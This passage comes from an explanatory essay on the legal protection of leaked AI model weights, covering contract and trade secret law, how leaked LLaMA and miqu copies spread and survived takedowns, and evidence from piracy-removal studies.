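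Courts disagree about when copyright law preempts contract claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit upheld a license that banned commercial use of a telephone database, even though the listings themselves were probably not copyrightable. It reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only its parties. Meta's noncommercial license for LLaMA closely resembles that license. The Second Circuit took a stricter view in 2022, when Genius, a song lyrics website, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court found that its claim was in substance a copyright claim.

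In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge rejected X's attempt to stop a company from collecting public posts on its social network. He thought X was building a private copyright system through standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users, which he distinguished from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. A developer that lends weights to a few testers under signed agreements is much closer to the negotiated contract, and LLaMA's license for vetted researchers is somewhere in between.

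Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright. A contract claim is more likely to survive if the promise was to keep the weights confidential rather than only not to copy them, because copyright imposes no duty of confidentiality. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), the court allowed state trade secret claims to survive for this reason. Claims under the DTSA avoid the problem because it is a federal statute and section 301 displaces only state law.

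Developers have another reason to avoid testing their licenses in court. Henderson and Lemley note that AI companies collect training data from websites whose terms often forbid it. A developer that persuades a judge to enforce such terms strictly creates a precedent that those websites could use against it.

### AI trade secret cases in 2025 and 2026

Companies are nevertheless bringing more trade secret cases over AI. Lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute this to competition for engineers and to how little protection other intellectual property law gives AI. No suit from these two years is known to concern weights that leaked to the public.

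The AI developer xAI accused its rival OpenAI of obtaining its trade secrets through former xAI employees. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a California federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 without permission to amend it again. The judge found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself knowingly obtained or used the information. A developer could face the same problem if a rival's engineer privately downloaded its leaked weights onto the rival's computers, since it would need evidence that the rival company knew.

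Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over plans for consumer hardware, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*. OpenAI's reply is more relevant to leaked model weights. In October, it told the court that one of its former employees had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. It was then asking for time to investigate before deciding on a counterclaim.

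Prosecutors have had more success. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files he stole described the chips and data centers Google uses to train its models, not the model weights.

In all these cases, the alleged taker wanted the information for a business. The California Court of Appeal observed in *Bunner* that such a defendant has as much interest as the owner in keeping the secret from everyone else. Someone who posts weights on a message board wants to spread them, so the developer may lose the secret before it can get to court.

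### Sixty days after a leak

A tester for Corvane, a fictional company, gave its model to a friend, who uploaded it on March 2, 2026. Suppose the tester had signed a confidentiality agreement and the friend knew about it. An engineer at Tessel, a rival company, was among the first to download the file. Tessel's managers knew where the file came from and put the model into a product. On day 4 the host disabled the repository, and another early downloader, who also knew the file's origin, started a torrent.

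| Day | How far the model has spread | Is it still secret? | Whom Corvane could sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One obscure repository, 12 downloads | Probably | The tester, the friend, Tessel, and any other downloader with reason to know the file's origin |
| 7 | A torrent with 400 participants, and press coverage | Probably not | The same people, and the person who started the torrent |
| 60 | The torrent, the restored repository and several derivative models | No | Those who acted while the model was still secret |

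On day 1, a court could still order the tester and the friend to delete their copies and name everyone they had sent the file to. If Corvane had evidence that the friend would hide her laptop, it could ask the court to have the laptop seized. Corvane would also have to find the 12 downloaders before one of them shared the file.

By day 7, an order against further disclosure would probably fail for the reason it failed in *Bunner*. Corvane could still argue that 400 participants are not the whole industry, but its competitors now know from the press coverage where to look. People who joined the torrent that day have a good defense, and Corvane would need to show that the model was still secret when each of them downloaded it.

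On day 60, Tessel is the defendant most worth suing, because it has money and used the model commercially. Corvane could seek its losses, Tessel's profits or a reasonable royalty. A long ban on using the model would be harder to get, because such a ban is meant to remove an unfair head start and Tessel's was only a few days. Its competitors could get the same file from the torrent by the end of the first week. The tester remains liable for breach of contract even if the weights are no longer a trade secret. Corvane has until early March 2029 to bring its DTSA claims.

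Someone who first downloads the model on day 60 has no contract with Corvane, and the weights are no longer secret by then. Corvane could act against that person only if it had a copyright in the weights.

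## What happened to the copies after the removals

People were still downloading LLaMA in large numbers more than three years after it leaked. In June 2026, huggyllama's *llama 7b*, an unofficial copy of the smallest model, showed 189,033 downloads in a month. The copy was on Hugging Face, the first host Meta had asked to remove LLaMA.

Nobody has counted all the copies. There is no public total for those on private disks or shared by torrent, and Hugging Face publishes only the last 30 days of downloads for each model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study based on the site's internal logs, goes back further but covers only models that were still public when the data was collected, so it omits the entire download history of any repository disabled by then. The available figures can therefore show that copies survived, but not how many downloads the removals prevented.

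### The first weeks of LLaMA

The torrent contained all four sizes of LLaMA, totaling 235,164,838,073 bytes according to the file list in shawwn's llama-dl. Presser reported this total as 219 GB because he used the larger binary gigabyte.

| Model | Size | Download time at 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 13.5 GB | 18 minutes |
| 13 billion | 26.0 GB | 35 minutes |
| 33 billion | 65.1 GB | 1 hour 27 minutes |
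| 65 billion | 130.6 GB | 2 hours 54 minutes |
| All four | 235.2 GB | 5 hours 14 minutes |

At 100 megabits per second, a 13 GB file takes a little over 17 minutes to transfer, and the 3.9 GB quantized version takes about five.

At first, hardware was a bigger obstacle than the download. *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, in Analytics India Magazine, reports that even the smallest model needed close to 30 GB of graphics card memory. Over the first weekend, people got it running on a single RTX 3060, a gaming card, and one researcher ran it on an ordinary processor at several words a second. Users on 4chan wrote a step-by-step guide. *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article, reports that the programmer Simon Willison soon had the 13-billion-parameter model working on a MacBook.

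Meta had arranged the weights for its own program. Other people converted the files, rearranging the same numbers so that Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used software library, could load them with a few lines of code. The first known conversion appeared within two days of the torrent.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 3 | The torrent link spreads from 4chan. |
| March 5 | An account called decapoda-research puts a converted LLaMA on Hugging Face. |
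| March 6 | Meta sends its request to Hugging Face. |
| March 10 | Georgi Gerganov releases llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. |
| March 13 | Stanford researchers announce Alpaca, a LLaMA trained further to follow instructions. |
| March 16 | Hugging Face adds support for LLaMA to Transformers. |
| March 20 | Meta's agent writes to GitHub. |
| March 30 | A university group announces Vicuna, a LLaMA trained further on conversations with ChatGPT. |

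By the summer of 2023 there were hundreds of derivative models. *On the Origin of LLMs* (Gao and Gao, 2023) collected the names of all 15,821 text-generating models on Hugging Face on July 18. "Llama" appeared 475 times, "vicuna" 238 times and "alpaca" 190 times. One version of Vicuna was the fifth most downloaded model, with 1.02 million downloads.

These counts overlap, since one name can contain two of the words. They also include some models unrelated to the leak, such as OpenLLaMA, an independent attempt to train a similar model from scratch. Nobody can tell from a name whether a derivative's maker had used the torrent or had Meta's approval, and the weights are the same in both cases.

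### The copies that stayed on Hugging Face

Copies of the decapoda-research repository remained after the original disappeared. One of them, *decapoda-research-llama-7B-hf* (baffo32, 2023), preserved the original's history of changes. The uploader imported LLaMA on March 5, and on March 8 deleted that conversion as unreliable and posted a new one. Meta's request to Hugging Face arrived between those dates. The history of linhvu's *decapoda-research-llama-7b-hf* shows that another user could still duplicate the original directly on May 30, twelve weeks after the request.

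By October 29, 2023, the original repository was no longer publicly available. There is no public explanation, so Meta, Hugging Face or the uploader could have been responsible. At least one web application that loaded LLaMA from the repository crashed as a result. Its owner could have fixed it by changing one line to load another available copy, such as baffo32's. Featherless, a company that runs models for customers, still listed baffo32's copy in April 2026 on its page *decapoda research llama 7B hf* (2023).

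Another uploader, jeffwan, offered in *LLama 7B Hugging Face model* to delete the repository if it broke any policy. The offer and the weights were still online in April 2025, and the repository had 11,946 downloads in the previous month.

The most popular copy belongs to the account huggyllama. Its owner asks people to use it only if Meta has approved them and they have lost their files or had trouble converting them, but leaves visitors to judge whether they qualify. In February 2025, huggyllama's *llama-7b* had 193,615 downloads in a month, only slightly more than in June 2026. The page also listed 590 adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. An adapter works only with the original model, so anyone who uses one of the 590 needs a copy of LLaMA.

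Hugging Face's documentation page for the model, *Llama*, directs readers to this account for "all the original Llama checkpoints", and its sample programs download huggyllama's copy. This suggests that Hugging Face no longer considered such copies a legal problem. It may have concluded that Meta no longer objected, or Meta may have privately permitted the account, but neither company is known to have said so.

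The sample programs also make the download figures harder to interpret. Someone who runs one as a test may have no particular interest in LLaMA, and automated software can download the same model repeatedly, so 189,033 downloads could represent far fewer people. The largest model, which few people can run, attracts much less of this traffic. A March 2026 copy of the page for huggyllama's *llama-65b* lists 1,972 downloads in a month.

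### What people made from miqu

People adapted Mistral's leaked model just as quickly. The original upload consisted of three quantized files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB. Quantized files are convenient to run but awkward to train further, so users converted the largest one back to 16-bit numbers. 152334H's conversion, *miqu-1-70b-sf*, became the usual starting point. Featherless's page *miqu 1 70b sf* dates it January 30, 2024, about two days after the leak. *MiquMaid v1 70B* (2024), a further-trained version of miqu, followed a day later.

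The conversion stored the rounded numbers in a format with room for more digits. It couldn't restore the precision lost in quantizing, but other people could still build on the result. By April 2025, the page listed 25 models made by further training, 13 adapters, 14 newly quantized versions and 50 merges. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, or rearranges the layers of one, and requires little computing power.

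152334H had tried to prevent merges by releasing the conversion under a "NOMERGE License", which allowed almost any use of the weights except combining them with others. Few people seem to have taken the license seriously, given the 50 merges, though some may have had permission. 152334H had no known license from Mistral, and so was in a weak position to object.

One of the merges, wolfram's *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, repeats overlapping groups of miqu's 80 layers to make a model with 120. It was still online in August 2026, with 28 downloads in a month. sophosympatheia's *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5*, a merge for storytelling and role-play, had 5,399 downloads in a month in late 2024. The 16-bit conversion it was based on had 354 in a month the following spring. Taking down the conversion would not have affected derivatives already made from it.

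As far as anyone knows, Mistral never tested this. The first upload, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, was still online in April 2025 with all three files and 985 likes.

### Why a torrent outlasts a takedown

A torrent has no host that could act on a takedown notice. Meta could have tried to shut down the tracker named in the LLaMA magnet link, but torrents can run without a tracker, and participants can tell one another who has joined.

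A torrent identifies files by hashes of their contents, so a copy from any source will work. When Presser checked his web download against the torrent, his program immediately began offering the files to others. Anyone with an unchanged set could do the same years later. Even if everyone else had stopped sharing, that person could supply the full set, and each new downloader could then help supply others.

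Changing the files produces a different fingerprint and so a separate torrent. In *LLaMA-7B-HF*, Neko-Institute-of-Science linked to one, dated April 4, 2023, that contained converted versions of all four models. The uploader suggested using it to save Hugging Face's bandwidth. If a search engine had blocked the first torrent's fingerprint, people could still have found this one.

To eliminate a torrent, every holder of a complete copy would have to delete it. Suppose there are 200 holders, and each independently deletes their copy with probability 0.9. The chance that none survives is

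0.9²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000007

or about 7 in 10 billion. On average, 20 copies remain. The result changes greatly if people are more likely to delete:

| Chance that each holder deletes | Average number of copies left | Chance that no copy is left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 7 in 10 billion |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

The calculation assumes that holders decide independently, which is unlikely. A better model could give everyone the same reason to free up disk space, and a widely reported lawsuit could frighten many holders at once. If there were even a 1 percent chance of an event that made all 200 delete their copies, the chance of losing every copy would be at least 1 percent, about 14 million times higher than the formula gives. Several miqu users said they would upload the model again if Hugging Face removed it, so a removal might instead have made them more determined to keep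 their copies.

A copy on a disconnected disk survives, but other people cannot download it through a torrent. No known measurements show how many people shared the LLaMA torrent from year to year, so the original torrent may now be slow or dead.

The leaked LLaMA files have survived. The uploader of *LLaMA 1 65B GGUF*, who had a complete set, explained that the old files were in an outdated format and "really hard to use with modern tools". The uploader therefore converted the largest model to GGUF and quantized it to several sizes, the smallest of them 13.7 GB. The page was online in September 2026.

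### What removals did to pirated films and books

Economists have used sales and web traffic to measure how people respond to takedowns of pirated media. The closest parallel to notices over weights is Reimers's *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?* (2016), which compared book sales before and after a publisher began paying a company to find unauthorized copies online and have them removed. This protection raised e-book sales by at least 14 percent and had no measurable effect on sales of printed books.

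Closing a whole site can also increase sales. In January 2012, US authorities shut down Megaupload, a popular file-sharing site. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60s*, compared 12 countries with different levels of Megaupload use. Digital film revenue grew more where use had been highest, and Danaher and Smith estimated that the closure increased the studios' revenue from digital sales and rentals by 6.5 to 8.5 percent over the next 18 weeks.

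Other closures mostly moved users to different sites. German police shut down kino.to, a site for watching unlicensed films, in June 2011. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) tracked the browsing of about 20,000 people in Germany and three comparison countries. Users quickly switched to other unlicensed sites, and the closure did little to reduce piracy or increase legal viewing. It also spread the audience over more sites, which would make the next closure less effective.

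The number of sites affected may explain some of the difference. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh, Smith and Telang, 2020) studied three rounds of court-ordered blocking in the UK, comparing people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. Blocking only The Pirate Bay in 2012 did not increase use of legal services. Blocking 53 sites in 2014 increased use of paid subscription services by 7 to 12 percent, and blocking 19 sites in 2013 had similar results.

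Meta's removals look more like blocking a single site, because its GitHub notice covered one fork network while Presser's mirror, the torrent and several copies on Hugging Face remained available. If people looking for LLaMA behaved like people looking for films, most would have gone to another source.

The comparison is limited because all four studies concern works that people could also buy or watch legally, and most of the measured benefit came from people who switched to legal sources. In March 2023, people without Meta's approval had no legal way to get LLaMA, and Meta wasn't selling it. NovelAI was more like a film studio because it charged for access to its image generator. A notice that made its leaked model harder to find could have brought it subscribers, but no known study has looked for this effect.

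A film studio gains from a takedown if one viewer in ten gives up and pays, even if the other nine keep pirating. A developer that wants to keep a dangerous model away from everyone gains much less, because one determined person can get a copy and share it. Model users are also probably more technically skilled than the average film viewer, so a dead link is less likely to stop them.

### More effort, a warning and a record

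The best argument for sending notices anyway is that they make copying less convenient. Many people try one link and give up if it fails. A removal also breaks instructions and programs that depend on a particular address, as the failed web application shows. Developers of related software may become reluctant to link to unofficial copies. The guide to Lit-LLaMA, a rewritten version of Meta's program, covered OpenLLaMA first and mentioned copies of the original under "Alternative sources". Lit-LLaMA's *download weights* warned that these copies infringed the license.

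This extra effort probably did not last long for LLaMA. Readers could learn from the guide that the copies existed and which site to search. Hugging Face's documentation includes a working program that downloads the weights, so a beginner now needs less skill than in March 2023, when the choice was between a torrent and a script. The inconvenience was probably greatest in the first weeks, but no download figures from that period are available to test this.

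Notices may also warn organizations that have more to lose than anonymous users. The Stanford team behind Alpaca published its method but held back the trained weights while it talked to Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The article predicted that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's rights while bad actors would use the leak. Vicuna's makers found a compromise. They first published only a delta, the difference between each of their weights and the corresponding one in LLaMA:

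Vicuna weight = LLaMA weight + delta

If a weight is 0.115 in LLaMA and 0.121 in Vicuna, the delta file contains only the difference, 0.006, so anyone who wanted to use Vicuna had to get LLaMA first. Gao and Gao found "delta" in 52 model names, so releasing models this way was fairly common.

The notices may not have caused this caution. Vicuna's makers said they used deltas to comply with LLaMA's license, which would have applied even if Meta had never contacted a host. Alpaca came out a week before Meta's notice to GitHub. Deltas also didn't keep the full weights offline for long, since the Vicuna version with 1.02 million downloads was a complete model, judging by its name.

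Miqu is further evidence that knowing weights were leaked can make people cautious even without a takedown notice. Mistral is not known to have sent one, but sophosympatheia warned users of Midnight Miqu that they were taking on legal risk and should use it only privately, even though "Mistral has been cool about it so far". wolfram, however, told users that machine-made weights are not copyrightable, so nobody could restrict the files.

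The notices have not deterred every business. Featherless lists both the duplicated LLaMA, which Meta licensed only for noncommercial use, and the 16-bit miqu. Puter, which sells developers access to models, offered Midnight Miqu in August 2026 and described it as built from leaked weights. Large companies seem to have been more careful, and none is known to have built a product on the leaked LLaMA. They might have avoided it even without the notices, because they have reputations to protect and could afford to train or license a model.

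A warning also deters people less if no enforcement follows. Henderson and Lemley point out that developers can easily afford to enforce their terms and have had ideal test cases, but have done little beyond suspending some accounts. They suspect this is because the developers' legal position is weak. Someone deciding whether to use leaked weights in late 2023 could see that Meta had let llama-dl return.

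The last benefit is a dated record that the developer objected. Mistral has no such record for miqu, only a joke about attribution. Meta has two complaints from March 2023, which would help rebut a claim that it had permitted the leak from the start. They would help less against someone who began using huggyllama's copy years later, because by then the copy had long been openly available on a site where Meta also publishes its own models.

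### How Llama 2 changed the picture

Meta's release of Llama 2 on July 18, 2023, probably did more than the notices to make the leaked copies less important. The new models were free, performed better, and had a license that allowed most commercial use, so companies and hobbyists no longer had much reason to risk using LLaMA. The piracy studies suggest that a legal alternative like this is needed to reduce piracy.

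Download counts fit this explanation. In May 2024, the official page for Meta's *Llama 2 Family* showed 1.11 million downloads for the basic 7-billion-parameter model and 1.35 million for its chat version. A page saved in February 2025 showed that Huggyllama's copy of the first LLaMA had less than a fifth as many downloads as the basic Llama 2 model. The counts are nine months apart, so the comparison is only rough.

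The evidence from derivative models is less clear. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) sorted 1,018 language models on Hugging Face by type. It identified 223 as Llama 2, 69 as the first LLaMA and 62 as Llama 3, but could identify another 217 only as "llama", without a generation. If more than 154 of those came from the first LLaMA, it would have more derivatives in the collection than the 223 confirmed for Llama 2.

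The old copies stayed in circulation after Llama 2 came out, because people still need them to run existing adapters or repeat earlier experiments. But the new model made the effect of the notices even harder to isolate. The decapoda-research repository, for example, disappeared sometime between late May and late October 2023, and Llama 2 came out in the middle of that period. Even with complete download records, it would be hard to tell whether a decline in the use of unofficial copies that autumn was due to the removal, the new model or both.

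No published study compares a leak followed by takedown notices with a similar leak without them. Hugging Face's internal logs, which record weekly downloads, could partly show what effect the notices have. If the logs still include disabled repositories, researchers could check whether downloads of other copies rose after each removal. A rise equal to the lost downloads would mean that users had switched to other copies, while a smaller rise would suggest that some had given up or moved to torrents, which the logs do not cover.
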